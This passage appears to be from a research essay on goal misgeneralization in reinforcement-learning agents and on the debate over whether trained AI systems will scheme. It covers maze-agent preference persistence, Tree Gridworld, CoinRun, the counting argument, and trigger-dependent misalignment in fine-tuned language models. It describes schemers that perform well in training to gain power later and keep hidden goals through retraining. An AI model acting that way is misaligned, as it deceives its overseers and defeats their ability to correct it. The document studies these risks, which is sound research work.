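Brown and Young compared the model with two restricted versions. One, which they call memoryless, uses only the last target. The other uses both targets but ignores their order. They measured error with KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed probabilities are equal.

| Version | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly, fitted to all agents |
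|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 | 87.71% |
| Order-blind | 0.1534 | 0.2018 | 87.10% |
| Memoryless | 0.2041 | 0.2644 | 77.28% |
| Equal odds for every outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | – |

Leaving out the first target makes the predictions clearly worse, which is further evidence that the target still affects the agents. Ignoring the order hardly matters in the first column. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for only a small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not yet fully capture its effect.

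The second column is a cleaner comparison because it fits all three versions only to agents with one target. These agents have no earlier target or training order for the versions to treat differently, so the three fitted models are identical. They differ only in how they then treat the two-stage agents, which the fitting did not include. On those agents, the order-blind version does noticeably worse than the full model, but still much better than the memoryless one.

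Some of the remaining error comes from the assumption that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. The error fell to 0.1247 when Brown and Young fitted a separate value for each feature directly to each agent's choices, and to 0.0921 when they fitted a separate value for each whole object. Part of an agent's attraction to a blue diamond may therefore be specific to the combination of colour and shape. Brown and Young also tried a version that added pairs of features but left out the effects of one feature on another, and its error was higher, at 0.1605.

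### The resemblance to conditioning

Brown and Young took the idea partly from the Rescorla–Wagner model, an influential account of conditioning from 1972. In that model, an animal learns how strongly each cue predicts an outcome such as food. After each trial, the strength V of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − V_total)

where α and β are learning rates, λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, and V_total is the combined strength of all the cues present. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* identifies its two principles: errors in prediction drive learning, and the predictions of cues that appear together add up.

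The simplified maze model follows nearly the same rule. Since 1 − τv equals τ(1/τ − v), each feature of the target changes in proportion to 1/τ − v, where 1/τ replaces λ and the object's value v replaces V_total. The weak learning about the second target's new feature corresponds to blocking, which *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* describes. If an animal first learns that a light predicts food, and then gets food after a light and a tone together, it learns little about the tone because the light already predicts the food.

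In both models, training does not change the strength of a cue that is absent. The second stage of the blue-diamond agent's training had no blue objects or diamonds, so the agent never lost reward by going to them, and nothing in that stage trained directly against its preference for them.

This is still informative about networks, because they use the same weights in many situations and learning one thing can overwrite another. Learning the new target could have erased the old preferences, and it mostly did not. But a preference is much more likely to survive training that leaves out its target than training that rewards giving that target up.

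If the resemblance to conditioning holds, a third stage of training that again rewards the agent for reaching red diamonds should lower the values of red and diamond. In animals, rewarding two previously rewarded cues together can weaken both, an effect called overexpectation, because the animal expects more reward from the pair than it receives. In the simplified maze model, the red diamond is worth 1.79 after training on a red diamond and then a red cross, above the limit of 1.43, so the third stage should lower the two values by 0.18 each. Brown and Young trained their agents in at most two stages, so their results cannot confirm or refute this prediction.

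They also connect their findings to research on how networks lose the ability to learn. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) described a tendency to overfit early experience and showed that too much training on an agent's first interactions could ruin the rest of its learning. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have since turned to more measurable causes, such as dead neurons and growing weights.

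A general loss of learning ability cannot fully explain the blocking in the mazes, although it would make an agent learn less about its second target. All the two-stage agents had the same amount of earlier training, but they learned much less about the new feature when the two targets shared a feature than when the targets had none in common.

### When the old target is present but earns nothing

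A stricter test of persistence would put the old target in the second-stage mazes without rewarding the agent for reaching it. Going to it would waste steps, and each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The distractor runs come closest to this test.

With a distractor in the maze, the model's update to w points in the direction

(1 − Π_g) Sᵀφ_g − Π_d Sᵀφ_d

where g stands for the target, d for the distractor, and Π_g and Π_d for the probabilities of reaching them. The minus sign means that training now lowers the value of the distractor's features, and lowers it fastest when the agent often goes there.

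When the simplified agent trained on a blue diamond is retrained on a red cross, with a blue diamond always present, it at first goes to the blue diamond 68% of the time and to the red cross 16%. By the end of the stage, the blue diamond's value has fallen from 1.43 to about 0, its value before any training, and the red cross's value has risen to about 2.1. The agent then chooses the red cross about 81% of the time and the blue diamond about 10%. So although the model explains persistence well, it also implies that persistence should largely disappear once the old target competes with the new one.

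It is uncertain whether real agents follow this prediction, because Brown and Young do not report separate results for agents whose distractor was their earlier target. When they fitted the model only to agents without distractors, its error on agents with distractors was 0.1535, about as low as its error when fitted to all the agents. This is encouraging for the rule above, which was not used in the fitting. But the error is an average over many combinations of targets and distractors, and Brown and Young did not compare the model with a version in which distractors lose no value.

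Even if the agents did stop going to the old target, the preference might only be dormant. The Rescorla–Wagner model treats extinction, the fading of a response when its reward stops, as unlearning. *The computational nature of memory modification* explains that this view is widely considered wrong, because the response can return after a delay, after the animal meets the reward again, or when it goes back to the place where it first learned the response. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* argues that versions of the model can account for such recoveries if they treat the surroundings as a cue that comes to suppress the response.

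The maze model has no cue for the surroundings, so it cannot represent a preference that is intact in one setting and suppressed in another, though a network with millions of weights might. To test this, researchers could train agents on the blue diamond in mazes with one wall colour, retrain them in mazes with another wall colour where the blue diamond is unrewarded, and then return them to the first mazes. If the agents went back to the blue diamond, their end, or at least their attraction to the diamond, would depend on context rather than having been lost. Researchers could also check whether the retrained agents relearn the blue diamond faster than agents that never trained on it.

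### How far the maze results reach

All these agents had the same network design and learning algorithm, and trained in the same kind of maze. Brown and Young acknowledge this, and note that the preference for shape probably reflects how convolutional networks process images.

Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, although Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone can change what an agent prefers. Brown and Young reply that their many combinations of targets serve a similar purpose. That is reasonable for the averages, since one agent's quirk has little effect on a comparison across dozens, but it is less reassuring for individual cases such as the blue-diamond agent.

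Even the averages rest on fewer independent cases than there are agents. The 96 two-stage agents without distractors are copies of just 12 first-stage agents, so a quirk in one of those would reappear in all eight of its copies. Repeating the first stage with several seeds per target would show how much of what persists is due to the target rather than chance.

### Rewards that turn against the first lesson

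In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), simulated learners first learned conduct from humans, then underwent training that opposed it, in a sandbox that rewarded only completing the task. Networks that trained only on the new experience lost the conduct almost entirely. Within 500 generations of sandbox training, their probability of violating it rose from below 0.007 to 0.999. The conduct survived under full replay, in which training also kept returning to the earlier experience, and the probability of violating it stayed at or below 0.0001.

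Shah and colleagues observed a slower reversal in Tree Gridworld, where the reward stayed the same but the agent's own behaviour changed what would earn it. The agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid that starts with ten trees, and gets +1 for each tree it chops. It never stops learning, and nobody resets the grid. If fewer than ten trees are standing, a new one appears at each step with probability

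r = max(r_min, 0.3 × ln(1 + n) / ln 11)

where n is the number of trees left. With nine trees, this is about 29% per step, and with one tree about 9%. With none, it is r_min, which Shah and colleagues set to one in a million.

The best policy is to chop sparingly when trees are scarce. But the agent was so clumsy at first that the grid was nearly always full of trees, and any improvement at chopping brought more reward. It became good enough to chop trees even when only one to three remained, and it deforested most of the 256 copies of the grid it was learning in. Reward stayed near zero for a long time. The agent then stopped seeking out the last few trees, and both the trees and the reward recovered. Eventually it left the trees alone when six or fewer remained and chopped readily when there were seven or more.

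Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as chopping trees as fast as possible. If that description is right, further training eventually removed a goal that earlier training had produced, even though the reward function stayed the same. The same pattern occurred with other random seeds.

Low reward was not enough to correct the agent, because it also needed experience of leaving trees standing. Across 256 bare grids, a tree appears about once every 3,900 steps. An agent that chops it at once gets one point and faces another wait of about a million steps in that grid. If the agent happens to spare the tree, a second one appears after about 12 steps on average, and the grid can start to recover. The agent could have learned from these rare episodes. When Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero, the agent still destroyed all the trees and never recovered. With no trees left, nothing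 it did could affect its reward, so it could not learn that sparing them would have been better. The blue-diamond agent was in a similar position during its second stage, because it never encountered the object it had learned to pursue.

It is harder to say whether the tree-chopping agent changed its end. Perhaps it aimed to chop as many trees as possible all along and only later learned that trees hardly regrow on bare ground. Or it might have learned a new response, leaving trees alone when there are few, without regard to what this achieves.

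One result slightly favours the learned response. To measure how strongly the agent sought trees at each stage of training, Shah and colleagues ran it for 200 steps in grids where every chopped tree grew back immediately. Sparing trees has no benefit there, yet the fully trained agent still chopped at only about the rate of random movement when there were six trees or fewer. An agent that spared trees in order to have more later should start chopping once it sees that they grow back at once. But this agent had never met such trees, and it chopped so few that it had little chance to notice. A fairer test would first show it several trees growing back immediately and then check whether it began to chop.

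## What the two sides of the dispute about AI goals can claim

It is hard to say whether the tree-chopping agent changed its end or only its responses, partly because researchers disagree about what it means for a trained network to have a goal. Goal realists think a goal is a distinct thing in the agent that explains its behaviour. Goal reductionists think talk of goals summarises many lower-level dispositions, such as "approach cheese if it is near the corner". Belrose and Pope (2024) defended reductionism in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, while attacking an argument that future AI systems will scheme.

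### The counting argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls an AI system a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. The counting argument for expecting schemers is that a very wide range of goals would lead a capable system to perform well in training so that it could gain the power to pursue them later, while only a few specific goals would lead it to perform well without scheming. On this argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer unless we know that it favours those few goals.

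Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, from which he concludes only that scheming deserves substantial weight. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat above human level and understands its own training. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

They mainly object that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. In one of their examples, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to answer the other problems has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of them are badly wrong, yet trained networks do learn to add.

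Belrose and Pope blame the weakness of counting arguments on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any. Under this principle, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. The post still argues that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less evidence the further they are from how developers train AI systems.

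Goal realism matters to the dispute because of a suggestion by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If goals explain behaviour, this rule might let us count possible goals but not possible behaviours, and the comparison with addition would fail. Belrose and Pope criticise goal realism to block this reply. Nora Belrose explained in a comment under the essay that the section was "an argument in the alternative". If the principle of indifference is invalid, the counting argument fails whatever goals turn out to be, so evidence that maze agents have real goals would not be enough to save it.

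Carlsmith replied with an analogy to a city that has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that Bob ate out there, Carlsmith would put a high probability on a Chinese restaurant. Learning that Bob recently went golfing in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses would tell us little about where he eats. Similarly, Carlsmith argues, the fact that networks generalise does not show that training disfavours schemers. His critics would have to say what property training favours and why schemers lack it. He would also want to know what that property predicts about goal misgeneralization without scheming. The experiments with small agents can test such predictions.

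### Whether a network has a goal slot

Some writers on scheming assume that a system has a "goal slot", a part that specifies what to pursue and is separate from the machinery for pursuing it. Changing the slot's contents would redirect all the system's skills toward the new goal. Belrose and Pope quote Beren Millidge's objection that this arrangement is inefficient, because the system has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal but might matter for another. They add that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. But a network trained as a whole could still develop separate parts, just as animals evolved as wholes and have distinct organs.

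Carlsmith leaves the question open in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of his report. In a system with clean goal-directedness, we could separate the goal from the machinery that pursues it. Messy goal-directedness emerges from a tangle of local rules, impulses and desires, which makes it hard to distinguish goals from skills and beliefs. Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in between. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they may also take a cookie without deciding to when they pass the jar.

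He expects explicit reasoning to help systems that must adapt to many environments, and local rules to help those that must act quickly in a few. A bond trader with good rules of thumb may do better than one who reasons about every trade, but the same rules would fail in the cryptocurrency market. By this argument, the agents in the misgeneralization experiments are likely to be messy, because most of them practised a single game for millions of steps. If they have no goal slot, that is weak evidence about whether systems trained on many kinds of task have one.

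Two comments under the essay separate questions that goal realism tends to combine. Matthew Barnett argued that AI systems could robustly pursue goals even if no strong form of realism is true, and Belrose replied that she and Pope had not meant to deny that some systems will be well described as having goals. David Mathers discussed the essay's example, borrowed from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Mathers pointed out that some pattern of firing neurons could be a real representation that makes the frog snap, even if nothing determines whether it represents flies or dots. An agent could likewise contain a distinct goal that has no precise content.

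### The realist's evidence

A realist can begin with the maze agent's skill at navigating unfamiliar mazes, but a reductionist who accepts that some systems are well described as having goals can accept this result too. They disagree about what explains the skill, so the realist needs evidence from inside the network.

The best such evidence is that Mini and colleagues could often send the mouse to a place of their choosing by changing a single activation, which resembles rewriting a goal slot. But the channel they edited tracks where the cheese is, so the edit is more like giving the mouse a false belief about the cheese's location than a new goal.

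To show that they had changed a goal, researchers would have to make the mouse pursue something else while the network still registered the cheese's true position. The vector that drew the mouse toward the upper right comes closer, but Mini and colleagues derived it from a change to the maze's layout, so it may also have changed what the mouse perceived. The experiments show that the network has an internal signal for a target and uses it to choose moves across much of the maze, but not that it stores its preference for that target in a separate place.

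Brown and Young's agents offer a different kind of support. Each agent had a fairly stable ranking of objects, including some it had never seen in training. There would be no reason to expect this from a collection of unrelated responses. However, an agent that approached objects more strongly the more they resembled its training target would also rank them consistently, without any separate goal. All the choices also took place in the same kind of maze, so they provide little evidence that the rankings would hold in other contexts.

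### The reductionist's evidence

The mouse's switching between cheese and corner is the reductionist's strongest evidence, because fixed values with a penalty for distance explain only part of it. "It wants the cheese" clearly describes this agent less well than a list of the conditions under which it goes there. But a realist can accept that an agent has more than one goal. The network might contain two distinct goals, each of which explains the mouse's behaviour when the layout activates it. The switching therefore counts against the claim that the agent has a single fixed end, which is narrower than goal realism.

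A reductionist can also point to CoinRun, where the critic valued the end wall most and the actor ran straight through it. Belrose and Pope argue more generally that a system can contain an objective without pursuing it flexibly. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given enough proposals, the system might choose a plan in which the staff keep cleaning the room and never operate. It would be unlikely to devise a creative plot to prevent lawsuits, because the classifier learned to recognise only simple features of risky plans.

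CoinRun is a weaker example than the hospital system because the hospital system's classifier selects the plan, while CoinRun's critic does not choose the actor's moves. The critic's disagreement with the actor leaves open whether the actor has a goal of its own.

Some of the agents that chose between gems and lines apparently relied on a single colour channel, which shows how badly a human description of a goal can fail. Under Mathers's distinction, this is evidence about what an agent's target is, not about whether it has one. An agent could have a stable target that matches no ordinary human category.

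These agents are also a problem for Belrose and Pope, who argue that training only has to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to meet. They say such systems would then be aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice". All the agents trained on a yellow line could find it, but they made opposite choices when the line turned green. This difference, whatever we call it, matters in practice once the situation changes.

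Brown and Young's model reproduces the persistence of old targets with ten adjustable numbers, one for each feature. A reductionist can conclude that only a set of separate attractions survives retraining. But the model uses these numbers to calculate a value for each object and predicts choices from those values, much as an economist would model a person with stable preferences. Since Brown and Young fitted the model to behaviour alone, its fit cannot show whether anything in the network corresponds to the ten numbers.

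### One end or many triggered responses

Belrose and Pope accept in a footnote that an agent's goal cannot change without its behaviour changing in some possible situation. So if having one end across contexts differs from having a set of triggered responses, the two should lead to different behaviour in some situation.

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that training pushes agents toward a structure in which all their thinking serves one fixed goal, though they may first go through a stage of context-dependent values. In the discussion that followed, the post's author imagined an agent that has trained on thousands of games and can win one it has never seen. The author argued that some part of the agent has to produce a suitable aim for each new game, and that this part must contain a goal that does not depend on context. The author saw no practical difference between such a goal and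 a learned sense of which features of a game matter.

A critic replied that the agent might merely recognise familiar cues. In a game where every player has a gun and is either red or blue, it might try shooting the other team because that worked in similar games. The agent would then have a different aim in each game and wouldn't need to represent winning in general.

The critic's example of animals shows where the predictions differ. Animals eat, rest, flee from predators and care for their young, all of which usually help them reproduce. If an animal learned that it could clone itself, it should change its behaviour at once if reproduction were its only end, but carry on as before if it had only the separate ends. An agent with one end and an agent with several can behave identically until a new way to reach the common outcome appears that triggers none of the old responses.

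This test requires an agent that can learn about the new means while its weights stay fixed, which rules out the memoryless agents. The agent that follows a partner comes closer to meeting this requirement, since it has a memory and observes its past rewards. It keeps following a partner that misleads it, which is weak evidence that the following is a triggered response rather than a means to reward as its only end. The evidence is weak because the agent may never have learned to check whether a partner is reliable.

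A fairer version would train an agent with memory to fetch cheese in blue mazes and keys in red ones, and to learn within an episode which unfamiliar objects bring reward. In mazes of both colours, researchers could then add a bell that brings more reward than cheese or keys. An agent whose only end is reward should switch to the bell soon after touching it, while an agent with two ends, each triggered by a maze colour, should keep fetching cheese and keys. The experiment would test only whether reward is the common end, because the agent's aims might both serve some other outcome that the bell does not provide.

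### CoinRun as evidence about counting

The original CoinRun result seems to support a counting argument, because more than one rule earned full reward in training and the agents learned an unintended one. An online resource page for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book warning about advanced AI, gives a similar reason why systems might not pursue what their developers trained them to pursue: "there are many ways to perform well in training".

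In a later discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, a reviewer cited CoinRun as evidence against this reasoning. The reviewer argued that placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to fix the problem. The agent could have learned one of a vast number of strange rules that fitted those levels, but it learned to seek the coin, presumably because that rule is simpler.

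"Fixed" is too strong, since some of the failures remained at 2%. But the reviewer is right that the agents did not pick at random from all the rules that fitted their training. In the maze, key and shield experiments too, the agents pursued things that had coincided with reward. This is evidence against treating all possible rules as equally likely, but it does not show that training tends to find the intended rule. The reviewer concedes that the simplest rule may not be the one we want.

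Another commenter replied that the unwanted possibilities far outnumber the wanted ones, even after weighting each by how readily a network learns it. The reviewer objected that by the same reasoning, image classifiers and language assistants should fail too, yet they work, and only because networks often generalise as people hope. Assistants can, for example, follow instructions in languages that their instruction training did not cover.

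Steven Byrnes defended a version of the counting argument based on simplicity. A specification that gives an agent a goal but leaves its content to chance is shorter than one that also specifies helpfulness. A preference for simple specifications could therefore favour an agent with an arbitrary goal. This argument assumes that agents have something like a goal slot, and nobody has found one in the small agents.

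Byrnes also explained why CoinRun may be a poor guide to schemers. Levels with the coin away from the wall penalise an agent that always runs right, but not a schemer, which would take the coin wherever it lay in order to do well in training, whatever its long-term goal. More varied training can therefore correct an ordinary proxy without changing a schemer's goal. As Byrnes says, such scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents, so we would not expect them to have arbitrary goals whether or not his argument is right.

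### Triggers in language models

Recent evidence from much larger systems suggests that tendencies acquired in training can depend heavily on triggers. Training a language model further on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it misbehave in many unrelated contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them eight questions unrelated to code. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when the researchers added an instruction to format answers as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% without the instruction and 43.3% with it. When the researchers instead trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then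 on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the rate with the instruction fell to 0.41%, still higher than without it. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Many of the resulting models also identified as Hitler when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters, so the wording of a trigger can produce the behaviour even when its meaning is reversed. These results fit context-dependent tendencies better than one tendency that holds everywhere, although models trained only on insecure code do misbehave without any such cue. However, the experiments tested answers to single questions, so they do not show whether the models pursue an outcome by whatever route is available.

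### From small agents to schemers

Carlsmith counts a system as scheming only if it understands that it is in training and what training rewards, cares about what happens after the episode, and performs well because it expects this to bring power to itself or other AI systems later. By "episode" he means the period over which training pushes the system to optimise, which may be longer than what researchers call an episode. He also notes that goal misgeneralization alone is not scheming.

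Nothing suggests that the memoryless agents meet any of these requirements. They cannot carry a plan from one step to the next, and the images they receive contain no information about the training process. Carlsmith thinks that even AlphaStar, a far more capable program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, would have to be substantially more goal-directed to scheme. He tentatively suggests that scheming requires cleaner goal-directedness than many other kinds of good performance, because a schemer has to be ready to stop behaving well once doing so no longer serves its goal. A policy consisting only of fixed habits could not do this.

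The small agents are more relevant to how a schemer's goal might begin. In one route Carlsmith describes, a system acquires a goal because pursuing it correlated with reward, and only later understands its training and starts to scheme. The experiments confirm that training can leave such a proxy goal in place if pursuing it rarely reduces reward. But an agent can reach a corner or collect keys within a single episode. If a goal that extends beyond the episode led the system to give up reward now for something later, training would penalise that, and the goal would have to survive the penalty.

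A schemer's goal would also have to survive the training during which the schemer behaves well. Brown and Young's results are slightly relevant, because their agents mostly kept an old preference when retraining gave them no chance to act on it, and a schemer would also avoid acting on its goal in training. Carlsmith doubts that this would fully protect the goal. Training would keep adjusting the system, especially if its goals and skills were tangled together, and the goal might drift because its content no longer affected the system's behavior. Brown and Young's fitted model predicts a small drift of this kind, since an old target can lose some value even while it is absent from training.
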